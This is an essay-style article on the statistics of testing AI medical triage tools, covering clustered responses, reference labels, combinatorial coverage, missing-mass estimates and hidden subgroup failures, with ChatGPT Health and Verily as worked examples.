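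The researchers accounted for repeated cases in their statistical tests. They described the responses as "clustered and non-independent", and resampled whole vignettes instead of single responses when they calculated confidence intervals. Their reply to the reviewers gives an example of why this matters. ChatGPT Health stated how confident it was in each answer, and its confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. This difference was highly significant when the responses were treated as independent (p < 0.001), but no longer significant once the researchers allowed for responses sharing a vignette (p = 0.47). The system was a little more confident on easier vignettes, but among responses to the same vignette, its confidence did not help to identify the wrong answers.

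### The effect of a reassuring friend

The other widely reported result was an odds ratio of 11.7 for the misleading remark, such as a friend saying that the symptoms were nothing serious. In edge cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Those raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The reported figure is larger because it comes from a model that compares responses within the same vignette, and its 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

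The odds ratio includes shifts in both directions, and some of the remarks were false alarms. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. But eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reported that the system became much more likely to suggest less urgent care in borderline cases when friends or family minimized the symptoms. Among clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 15 of 112 with a remark and 20 of 112 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The remarks influenced the system, but the study does not show that they made it miss emergencies.

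The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex. The data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage of Black patients to 14 points more, a range too wide to show that the system treated Black patients equally.

Variants of the same vignette can all produce the same result. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. Across 14 vignettes on this subject, with 16 variants each, the banner appeared in every variant of two vignettes, in no variant of ten, and in some variants of the other two. In one scenario, adding normal laboratory results stopped the banner from appearing in any of the 16 variants. The 224 responses show that the safeguard is erratic, but they provide little more evidence than 14 observations would, because variants of the same vignette usually gave the same result.

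### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving one recommendation after a single prompt, Medical Economics reported. The study's prompt did include instructions not to ask follow-up questions and to choose a letter anyway.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes in their basic form (a white man, no remark, no obstacle to care) to six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges, converting all the prose answers into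 letters.

| Wording of the four emergency vignettes | Form of answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original format | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

Every undertriaged prose answer was classified as C. Typically, the model had told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if some condition applied, such as a high glucose reading. It is debatable whether that counts as missing an emergency. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the model did not know.

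This supports OpenAI's claim that the format affects the score, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. Nobody in either study answered the models' questions, so we don't know what the models would have recommended next. The replication also has the same limitation as the original study, a small number of emergencies. Its 17% is 8 of 48 responses, and all 8 were to the symptoms-only asthma vignette. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the same four basic vignettes.

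### Running the same case again

A language model can also give different answers to the same text. Two systems could each undertriage 10% of critical patients, but one might always fail on the same tenth of those patients and never on the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any of them in each run. Testing 60 critical cases once each would produce about six failures in either system.

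Running every case ten times would distinguish them. If case i has its own failure probability pᵢ, and the average of these is p, the correlation between repeated runs is

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)].

For the first system ρ is 1, so repeats add no information about the overall failure rate. For the second it is 0, so each repeat adds as much information as a new case. Developers could find and perhaps fix the first system's blind spot, while the second system might improve if it answered three times and took the majority. With independent errors, that would cut its failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if testers take the majority of three runs and users ask only once, the measured failure rate will be 2.8% while the rate for users is still 10%.

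Engineers separate such sources of variation with a standard method called a gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. In a factory, repeatability is how much readings vary when one person repeatedly measures the same part with the same instrument, and reproducibility is how much they vary between people. The remaining variation comes from real differences between parts. In a triage test, patients take the place of parts, and different prompts can take the place of different people. Franc and colleagues applied this method to ChatGPT in 2024, using simulated patients and the START protocol. The models have changed greatly since then, but few triage tests report these sources separately.

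Repeating one case many times can show how a model handles that case, but not whether the result holds for others. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a single asthma vignette of their own 25 times requiring a letter answer and 25 times allowing a prose answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 letter answers and all 25 prose answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Chance could hardly explain the differences for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but they came from only one case. When the researchers let six models answer all 60 Mount Sinai vignettes in prose, keeping the original wording, overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.4% to 80.6%.

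How much a variant adds to the evidence also depends on the model being tested. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma vignette, while Claude Opus did so in seven. The 16 variants amounted to a single observation for GPT-5.2 but provided more information about Claude Opus. A test set's effective sample size therefore varies by model, and a developer cannot quote one figure for all of them.

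Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each variant once, so they could not always separate the effect of a changed detail from run-to-run chance. When the ketoacidosis vignette included laboratory values, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of eight variants with a white patient and four of eight with a Black patient. Even if the 16 responses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time. Ten runs of each variant would show whether that vignette had a real problem, but not whether other vignettes did.

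### Many incidents, few patients

Simulated incidents can also reuse a small set of patients many times. *A novel laypeople mass-casualty assessment algorithm* (Del Tedesco, Sieg and colleagues, 2026) tested LACA, a simple procedure that involves no AI. A bystander asks each casualty "What's your name?" and "Where are you?" and sorts them by how they respond rather than what they say. This is meant to give dispatchers an early idea of how many serious casualties there are. No bystanders took part in the test. The researchers used written case descriptions to work out which level LACA would assign each patient, and a program then filled simulated incidents with 20 patients drawn at random.

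The methods section describes 30 incidents, which would make 600 patients, but the results cover 2,000, enough for 100 incidents. Both totals count some patients more than once. The article does not say how many distinct patients the program could draw from, but it cites a dataset that contains 210 vignettes, according to *Validation of secondary triage algorithms for mass casualty incidents* (Heller, Neidel and colleagues, 2023). If the program drew from all 210, 30 incidents would already include about 200 of them, and in 100 incidents each patient would appear nine or ten times on average.

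These repeats add even less evidence than the variants of ChatGPT Health's vignettes, because nothing about the patient changes. LACA gives a particular patient the same level every time, so its accuracy on the pool is fixed, and the researchers could have calculated it from the 210 cases without simulating any incidents.

LACA recognized 59% of the most urgent patients. The dataset contains 49 such patients, so the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 73%. Counting each of their appearances in 2,000 placements as a new patient would narrow the interval to roughly 55% to 63%.

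Random incidents are still useful because they show how much the mix of casualties, and LACA's errors, could vary from one 20-person incident to the next. That variation matters to a dispatcher, as long as real incidents resemble random draws from the pool. On average, LACA overrated about four patients per incident and underrated three.

The researchers also derived a correction that moves 19% of the total out of the middle level, 8% to the most urgent level and 11% to the least urgent. It reduced a measure of the mismatch between LACA's severity profile and the true one, which is zero when they are identical, from 0.1220 to 0.0002 bits. But the correction was derived from the same simulated patients used to test it, and adjusting three percentages to match three known percentages is bound to work almost perfectly. A convincing test would apply the correction to patients from a different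 source.

A 2026 study of emergency department triage by Jarrett and colleagues made a far larger number of comparisons, which Alexander (2026) reports as 221,556 in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. The researchers used real records from two US hospitals to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later got worse. Several language models chose which patient to see first. The researchers then added one of 18 kinds of detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse.

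Describing that patient as a frequent visitor reversed the correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history reversed it in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording of the same fact. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

Alexander does not give the number of distinct patients, but it must be much smaller than 221,556, because the same pairs were reused across many details and several models. For example, if six models were each tested on every pair with all 18 details, about 2,050 pairs would produce that total. That would still be a large study, and comparing the same pair with and without a label is a sensible way to detect stigma. But the number of comparisons provides little evidence of how the models would perform with other patients, and none of how they would perform at hospitals unlike the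 two that supplied the records.

### What counts as the right answer

Adding independent cases gives a more precise estimate of how often the AI matches the reference answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are correct. The reference answers can come from a rule, expert judgement or what later happened to the patient.

A rule such as START makes cases easy to label, but a perfect score then proves only that the system follows the rule. Heller and colleagues compared several rules with expert opinion, which gives a way to judge how meaningful such a score is. They asked 36 emergency physicians to sort the 210 patients from clinical experience, without an algorithm, and took the median answer for each patient.

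A modified version of START undertriaged 4 of the 49 patients whom the experts considered most urgent, and 28 of the 45 in the middle category. Software that copied it perfectly would disagree with the experts on the same patients. Part of this disagreement arises because the vignettes describe patients arriving at a hospital, sometimes with scan results, while modified START is meant for use at the scene.

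Expert consensus can account for details that a short rule ignores, but it depends on who the experts are and what they see. In the ChatGPT Health study, the three physicians agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90). But all three were authors of the study and worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three outsiders, for much the same reason that variants are weaker evidence than new patients.

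The undertriage rate depends heavily on how one asthma patient is labeled. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered him an emergency because his raised carbon dioxide and reduced lung function pointed to impending respiratory failure. The clinician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think emergency care was the only defensible advice, though one clinician's view does not overturn the original label. The symptoms-only version is even harder to judge because the researchers removed the measurements but kept the label. If both asthma vignettes were relabeled as edge cases in which C or D was acceptable, 28 of the 33 failures would no longer count, and undertriage would fall from 52% to 16% (5 of the 32 remaining emergencies).

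Jarrett and colleagues used patient outcomes because they look more objective, but treatment changes outcomes. A patient who was in real danger may recover so well after prompt care that the case looks minor in the records. Judging triage by outcomes also relies on hindsight, since some patients deteriorate for reasons that nobody could have seen on arrival. Outcome data from real mass-casualty incidents are scarce.

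Which of the three standards is best depends on the purpose of the test. A rule works for checking whether software follows a protocol. Expert judgement is closer to what a triage nurse could reasonably have known, and outcomes can reveal errors that experts and software share. Testers with enough resources could score the same cases against more than one standard and examine those where the answers differ.

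### When the reviewers disagree

Verily's test of its symptom tool shows how much cases that are hard to label can affect a result. The tool failed the 5% limit, with 28 misses in 406 urgent cases. Patwardhan and colleagues also looked at the 312 urgent cases on which all five physicians agreed. The tool undertriaged three of those, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.2% to 2.8%), so it would have passed comfortably if the team had tested it only on unanimous cases.

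The other 94 cases therefore account for 25 of the 28 misses, a miss rate of 27%. The majority of the physicians may sometimes have been wrong, and the tool's advice reasonable. Or the tool may do badly on ambiguous patients, who are the ones people want help with. The counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Many test sets leave out disputed cases. Heller and colleagues began with 250 vignettes and dropped duplicates and any case on which a preliminary panel could not agree. Removing disputed cases makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it also makes the remaining patients easier to classify than those who arrive at a hospital. Verily reports both results, which is better because readers can see that the tool rarely missed an obvious emergency and often differed from the majority on the rest.

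Wrong labels become a bigger problem as systems improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases labelled critical, but 20 of them (2%) are really less urgent. A system that undertriages 0.5% of truly critical patients will miss about five of the other 980. If it also classifies the 20 mislabelled patients correctly, those correct answers count as undertriage. The observed rate is then about 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%, which is five times the true rate.

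A perfect system would score 2.0% on the same test. If labels were wrong at random 2% of the time, testers would need nearly 7,000 cases for an 80% chance of telling the two systems apart. They would also need to know the exact rate of wrong labels. If they thought it was 2% when it was 2.5%, no number of cases would help.

Testers can correct this by having physicians re-examine each apparent miss (25 cases in this example). But that does not catch critical patients whom the reference answers wrongly mark as less urgent. Suppose this happens to 20 of 1,000 truly critical patients, and the system again misses five. If the same misleading detail misled both the system and whoever set the labels, all five could be among those 20, and the test would count them as correct. The remaining 980 critical cases would then show no failures, and the usual formula would give an upper bound of 0.3%, below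 the true rate of 0.5%.

If the label errors were independent of the system's errors, they would hide only about one miss in fifty. Shared errors are more likely when a language model helps write the labels, or when the labels come from a rule that the system has learned to follow. To find them, an independent reviewer has to check a sample of the cases where the system and the label agree.

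## How to measure which kinds of case a test set covers

A test set with no pregnant patients gives no evidence about how a system triages them, even if the cases are all independent and the reference answers are all correct. Coverage is the share of case types, or combinations of conditions, on a defined list that appear in the test set. The first step in measuring coverage is to write this list.

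### Describing the case space

The case space is the range of patients and circumstances that a system might face. Testers can describe it with factors, such as age, and divide each factor into a few levels. The factors and levels below are an illustration for triage after accidents and attacks.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Cause of injury | blunt force; penetrating wound; burn or blast; poisoning |
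| Age | under 8; 8 to 17; 18 to 64; 65 or over |
| Pregnancy | none; early; late; unknown |
| Language | fluent; limited; needs an interpreter; cannot speak |
| Breaths per minute | none; under 10; 10 to 30; over 30 |
| Circulation | normal; slow capillary refill; no pulse at the wrist; heavy bleeding |
| Missing data | none; one vital sign; several; all |
| Number of casualties | 1; 2 to 10; 11 to 50; over 50 |
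| Resources | ample; short of staff; short of transport; short of both |
| Time since injury | under 10 minutes; 10 to 60 minutes; 1 to 6 hours; over 6 hours |

The method needs a finite number of levels, so testers have to divide continuous measurements into bands, as Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. The boundaries between bands should fall where the right answer changes. START assigns a red tag above 30 breaths a minute, so a good set would include casualties breathing 30 and 31 times a minute as well as 16 and 40. The number of casualties and the resources are features of the whole incident, and a written case about one patient can only mention them.

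Makers of automated vehicles write a similar description, called the operational design domain. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* quotes a standard definition of the term, the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". One car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight. Engineers use the domain to decide which conditions to test, and buyers can check whether it includes the roads they drive on.

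The idea has spread to railways, where Wiesbrock's *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) builds a domain for automatic train operation. But according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), nobody has generalized it to AI systems as a whole. People who deploy such a system therefore can't tell under what conditions it stops behaving as intended.

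The nearest medical counterpart to an operational design domain is a device manufacturer's intended-use statement. *How AI should be used in radiology* looked for six items in the statements of commercial products: the medical condition, the body part, the patient population, the user, the setting and the operating principle. Verily intends its symptom tool for adults with health-related symptoms in a remote setting, which covers the population and the setting. An operational design domain for triage would also list the languages the system handles, the minimum data it needs, whether it accepts pregnant patients and how many casualties it can sort at once. It should also name who takes over outside those limits, because the patient still needs a triage decision.

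Such a list would have exposed a gap in Verily's test. Every simulated patient came with a record of a medical visit in the previous 12 months. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that a young patient may not have seen a doctor in that time, and that the extra information may have made the tool look better than it is. The level "no recent visit" has no cases, so the 772 cases provide no direct evidence about such patients.

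Clinical work is hard to describe this precisely. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* explains that many people and technologies interact in ways that change with the situation, and suggests consulting stakeholders through interviews or simulations. Triage nurses and ambulance crews would probably name conditions that developers overlook, though mostly ones they have met themselves.

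### Counting combinations

A test set can include every level of every factor and still miss most of the ways they combine. With three factors of two levels each, four cases that change one factor at a time can include every level but cover only four of the eight possible combinations.

| Case | Age | Language | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | fluent | recorded |
| 2 | child | fluent | recorded |
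| 3 | adult | needs an interpreter | recorded |
| 4 | adult | fluent | missing |

All six levels appear in the four cases. The three factors form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of levels, for a total of 12. The four cases contain nine of these combinations. No case has a child who needs an interpreter, a child with a missing breathing rate, or a patient with a missing breathing rate who needs an interpreter. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, call the proportion of possible combinations that appear in a test set its total t-way coverage, where t is the number of factors combined. Here the total two-way coverage is 9/12, or 75%.

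Four different cases would cover all 12 pairs:

| Case | Age | Language | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | fluent | recorded |
| 2 | adult | needs an interpreter | missing |
| 3 | child | fluent | missing |
| 4 | child | needs an interpreter | recorded |

Each case contains three pairs, and no pair appears twice. A set that contains every combination of values for any t factors at least once is a covering array of strength t. This set has strength 2, but it contains only four of the eight possible combinations of all three factors, so it could miss a failure that occurs only when a child, an interpreter and a missing rate appear together.

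The ten factors in the earlier table have four levels each, which gives 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 combinations. Covering every combination of two factors takes far fewer cases. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and one case can contain only one of them, so a test set needs at least 16 cases. By the same reasoning, covering every combination of three factors takes at least 64 cases, four factors at least 256, and five factors at least 1,024. Practical arrays are larger than these minimums because the same cases have to work for every choice of factors at once.

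If testers picked every level at random with equal probability, the probability that a particular combination of levels from t factors would be absent from 300 cases would be (1 − 1/4^t)^300. The last column below comes from this formula.

| Factors combined | Number of combinations | Minimum cases | Share covered by 300 random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 99% |
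| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 69% |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.03% |

A set of 300 cases can cover every pair of factor values and, with careful design, every triple. One algebraic construction covers all the triples in 256 cases. Covering every combination of four factors would probably take more than 300. Covering every combination of five is impossible, since any five factors have 1,024 combinations and 300 cases can contain at most 29% of them.

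Some combinations cannot occur, such as a four-year-old in late pregnancy or a recorded breathing rate when all vital signs are missing. Testers should remove these from the list before calculating coverage.

Cases drawn from real patients cover far less than the table suggests, because rare levels seldom occur together. If 2% of patients were in late pregnancy and 1% needed an interpreter, and the two were unrelated, a random sample of 300 patients would have only a 6% chance of including someone with both, whereas a covering array is built to include that combination.

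However, a covering array does not reflect the mix of patients the system will triage, so its overall score does not estimate the real error rate. Wiesbrock gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with the opposite mix. With Germany's actual ratio of cats to dogs, it would be 90.7%.

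Wiesbrock concludes that combinatorial selection gives invalid results for AI systems unless testers add statistical information about where the system will operate. This is true for estimating an error rate, which requires weighting each type of case by how often it occurs. But a combination's frequency matters much less when testers only want to know whether it causes problems.

Covering a combination once also proves little about how reliably the system handles it. In 300 evenly spread cases, each pair of levels would appear about 19 times and each triple about five. Even if the system made no errors, the zero-failure bound on its error rate would be 15% for a given pair and 45% for a given triple.

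A coverage percentage also depends on how testers choose the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which examines systems that answer questions about images, gives an example. If testers treat each altered image as a level of one factor and each altered question as a level of another, they must run every image with every question to cover all pairs. If they instead split each alteration into its kind and its severity, they can cover all pairs with fewer tests, but the guarantee is weaker. A developer who claims 100% pairwise coverage should therefore also publish the factors and levels.

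### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Covering pairs and triples of conditions is enough only if failures rarely require more than three conditions. Wallace and Kuhn examined this in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), using 383 software-related recalls from 1983 to 1997 of medical devices, including insulin pumps, heart monitors and anaesthesia machines. They could identify the type of fault in 342 of the recalls, and 109 of those reports had enough detail to tell which conditions triggered the failure.

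One or two conditions were enough to cause 106 of the 109 failures. For example, a ventilator could fail when the altitude setting was zero and the air flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The most complex failure needed four conditions: a pump had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged. Testing every pair of settings would have caught nearly all of these faults. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers every pair in 180 tests for a device with 20 inputs and ten settings each, which has 10²⁰ possible combinations.

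NIST studies of other software between 1999 and 2004 found a similar pattern. Most failures involved one or two conditions, progressively fewer involved three to six, and none involved more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this the interaction rule and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. Kuhn cautions in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that the evidence is "certainly not conclusive".

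The medical sample has its own weaknesses. It leaves out 233 reports that were too vague to classify, many of which gave the cause only as "software error". Simple faults are easier to diagnose and describe, so complex ones may be more common among the vague reports. The sample also excludes recalls involving death or serious injury.

It is less clear whether the finding applies to learned models. In a conventional program, a fault often sits in an explicit rule that mishandles one or two inputs, such as the ventilator's altitude and flow. A neural network has no such rule, because its output depends on many learned numbers acting together. Aircraft engineers check how much of a program's structure their tests exercise, but NIST's *explainable ai* points out that such measures do not work for neural networks and suggests covering combinations of inputs instead. Researchers have also tried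 counting how many of a network's artificial neurons a test activates, but *M³-Test* cites evidence that raising this count does not reliably help find defects.

The rule has some support in learned models. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, found that interactions among only a subset of the input features determined most predictions. Most predictions are correct, though, so the rare failures could still depend on larger combinations.

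In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) studied combined disturbances, such as blurring an image and changing its brightness. If a model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate disturbances, and their effects are independent, it should be right about 50% of the time when all three occur together (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Real effects are often not independent, so the researchers tested disturbances alone and in pairs, then trained a second model on the results to predict performance under three or four together. The second model's predictions of average performance were off by less than 7% across four image tasks and one language task.

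That suggests pairs contain much of the information about larger combinations. But an error of several percentage points is too large when trying to show a 1% undertriage rate. It is also an error in an average, so a single combination could be much worse than predicted.

Some known failures of triage models involve only a few conditions. For example, ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when normal laboratory results accompanied suicidal thoughts. A test set that covers every pairing of values for those two factors would include that combination, but the same combination in a different scenario might not trigger the fault.

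A test set that covers every pair of details can still miss failures that depend on more than two. Suppose each detail has four possible levels, and a model undertriages a patient only when six particular details are all mildly reassuring. That combination would appear in one of every 4,096 random cases on average, so a set of 300 would have a 7% chance of including it. If any six of ten details being mildly reassuring were enough, about six of the 300 cases would trigger the failure. The chance of catching a failure with random cases therefore depends less on how many details it involves than on how many different combinations trigger it.

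A learned model can also fail on a combination it has already passed, because its outputs may differ for similar inputs, as Lanus and Freeman note. One test of a faulty pair will usually reveal the fault in conventional software, but testing a language model requires several different patients who share the pair.

Gaps in the training data may be a better guide to where a model will fail. Lanus and Freeman describe an aircraft-recognition model that did worse when it was trained on images from Southern California and used in Northern California. A model trained on northern images did not do worse in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs of conditions found in the south than the southern images covered of those found in the north. How often a combination appears may matter as well as whether it appears, but *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee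 and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, found that skewed data could make performance better or worse, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect. Hospitals usually cannot inspect a commercial language model's training data, so they can't check it for these gaps.

For triage AI, covering all pairs and triples of case features is a sensible minimum, since it catches simple interactions with relatively few cases. But nobody has shown that learned triage models fail mainly on such small combinations, so a model that passes may still fail on larger ones.

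### Types that nobody listed

Combinatorial coverage counts only the factors that someone has thought of. The ten-factor table leaves out hearing, for example, but a casualty deafened by a blast may not follow START's spoken command and be tagged red because of it. A random sample of real patients can include types that nobody listed, but it may still miss rare ones.

If a type of case makes up 1 in 200 patients, the chance that 300 randomly drawn cases include none of it is (1 − 1/200)^300, or 22%. For a type that makes up 1 in 1,000, the chance is 74%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a test set needs about 600 randomly drawn cases for the first type and 3,000 for the second.

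Rare types of case can add up to a large group. Suppose 50 types each make up 1 in 1,000 patients, and together make up 5%. On average, a test set of 300 random cases would leave out 37 of those types. The next patient would then have a 3.7% chance of belonging to one of the types missing from the test. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

That calculation requires knowing every type and its frequency, but the Good-Turing estimate does not. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The estimate divides the number of types that appear exactly once (singletons) by the number of cases. If 300 random cases include 24 singletons, the estimated missing mass is 24/300, or 8%.

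To see why this works, let pᵢ be the unknown frequency of type i and n the number of cases. The type is absent from all n cases with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. If it is absent, it contributes pᵢ to the missing mass, so the expected missing mass is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

The type appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), since any of the n cases could be the one that contains it. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

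Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

The two sums differ only in the exponent, and with 300 cases the difference is tiny. Another way to see this is to imagine removing one case. The other 299 lack its type only if that case is a singleton, so the share of singletons shows how often a new case brings a new type.

This estimate is uncertain because it comes from a sample. If another ten types had each appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95% range of about 4% to 12% for the missing mass.

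The system may handle most absent types well, so a missing mass of 8% does not mean that it will fail 8% of patients. Its results on the singletons provide some evidence of how well it handles absent types. If it mistriaged three of the 24 singletons, by the same reasoning the next patient would have about a 1% chance (3/300) of belonging to an absent type and being mistriaged.

The estimate fails when experts write the cases, because the proof holds only for random draws from the patient population. If an expert writes one case for each of 300 conditions, every case is a singleton and the formula gives a missing mass of 100%. With five cases for each of 60 conditions, there are no singletons and the formula gives zero. The expert's plan for the set determines both results, so neither shows which patients are missing.

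Removing duplicates, as Verily's team did, causes a similar problem. It is sensible when estimating an error rate from generated cases, but removing similar cases from a random sample would make the missing mass look too high, because the Good-Turing estimate relies on them to identify common types. Conditions outside the telephone-triage manual on which Verily's cases were based could also remain absent no matter how many cases the team generated.

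A hospital can check an expert-written test set more directly by drawing 300 recent patients at random, classifying each one, and counting how many belong to types missing from the test set. If 24 do, the estimate is again 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%. Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, this check works however the experts chose their cases, but the result applies only to hospitals with similar patients. The check is also hard to do for mass-casualty incidents, which are rare and often poorly recorded.

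Both methods depend on what counts as a type. Verily's article groups its cases into 11 symptom categories, the smallest of which has 16 cases. If each category is a type, none is a singleton, so the Good-Turing formula would estimate a missing mass of zero even if the cases were a random sample. If a type were an exact combination of symptoms, age and medical history, nearly every case would be a singleton and the estimate would be close to 100%.

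A useful definition lies between these extremes and groups patients whom the system is likely to triage correctly or incorrectly for the same reason. Wiesbrock proposes a "uniformity hypothesis" for deciding when to stop dividing categories. Triage testers could similarly split a category whenever the system's errors cluster in part of it. They should settle the definition before estimating the missing mass, since otherwise they could choose one that gives a reassuring estimate.

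### How an average hides a weak subgroup

Even when a test set includes a type of patient, the overall error rate can hide how badly the system handles them. Suppose a system undertriages 9 of 300 critical patients, or 3%. If 15 of the 300 are pregnant, and 6 of the 9 undertriaged patients are among them, the system undertriages 40% of the pregnant patients and about 1% of the others.

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging, where it is called hidden stratification. One of their examples was software that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain to treat it, and the software did much better on them than on patients without a drain. The untreated patients most needed the diagnosis, but the labels did not separate the two groups.

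A more recent example, *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), covers a much wider range of medical tasks. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios in nine domains, including medical errors, privacy and bias. The researchers gave 11 language models 690 of these challenging scenarios, chosen at random. Some scenarios contained misleading wording, missing context or contradictory details. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1.

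| Model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Newer models have since replaced several of these, but the two columns still show that a model with a higher mean can have a lower minimum score. Claude Opus 4.1 had almost the same mean as GPT-5 but scored zero at least once, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much lower mean and never fell below 0.53. A complete failure on one of 690 scenarios lowers the mean by only about 0.0014. Claude Opus 4.1 had at most three zeros, given the standard deviation of its scores (0.070).

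Feier and colleagues argue that variation and worst cases measure clinical reliability better than the mean does. A model's lowest score is worth investigating, but it is a poor way to rank models because it comes from a single answer, which might change on a second run, and because it can only stay the same or fall as testers add scenarios.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. GPT-5 first scored all the answers, including its own, and people checked about 10% of them. The reviewers found that GPT-5 scored answers too highly when an empathetic tone disguised a missing safety step, including in cases of chest pain and suicidal thoughts. All the researchers worked for one company, John Snow Labs.

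The study also shows that a large test can have few scenarios of each kind. Its nine domains contain more than 150 subcategories, so the average subcategory has fewer than five scenarios. A failure in one subcategory could be a fluke or a sign of a serious weakness, and five scenarios are too few to tell which.

The same is true of Verily's test, even though its 406 urgent cases make it large for the field. The team's article gives the number of urgent cases in each symptom category but not how many of the 28 misses fell in each, so the last column below shows the best possible result for each category.

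| Symptom category | Urgent cases | Upper bound if the tool missed none |
|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 142 | 2.1% |
| Heart and lungs | 67 | 4.4% |
| Abdominal | 60 | 4.9% |
| Muscles, bones and injuries | 42 | 6.9% |
| Mental and behavioural | 8 | 31% |
| General, such as fever or fatigue | 7 | 35% |
| Ear, nose, throat and mouth | 3 | 63% |
| Endocrine and metabolic | 3 | 63% |

The endocrine category includes complaints such as thirst and abnormal glucose readings, which can be signs of diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool could have missed all three of these urgent cases, which would be only 3 of its 28 misses. Even if it got all three right, the data would still be compatible with a system that misses more than half of such patients.

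Dividing the cases by more characteristics soon leaves some combinations with no cases. Three urgent endocrine cases, for example, cannot include both men and women in each of three age bands, let alone pregnant patients or people who speak little English.

Supporting a 5% bound takes 59 urgent cases without a miss. Supporting it for each of Verily's 11 categories would take 649, spread evenly, and supporting it for three age bands within each category would take 1,947. Random sampling would fill the rarest combinations of category and age slowly, since most new cases would fall into categories that already have plenty. Testers who need evidence about patients in those rare groups have to select or write cases deliberately.

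## How cases are chosen and how rare failures are sought

A deliberately chosen case is more likely to expose a failure than a random one, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. Suppose a system always undertriages a kind of patient who makes up 1 in 2,000 users. A random sample of 300 users would probably include none. If a tester suspected the weakness and wrote 50 such cases, the system would fail all of them, but those failures wouldn't show that the weakness affects only 1 in 2,000 users.

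Estimating how often a triage system fails in use requires a different test set from finding out how it can fail. For an estimate, testers need to know how common each kind of case is among real patients, most of whom are easy to triage. Testers searching for failures should concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong.

### Sampling from real enquiries

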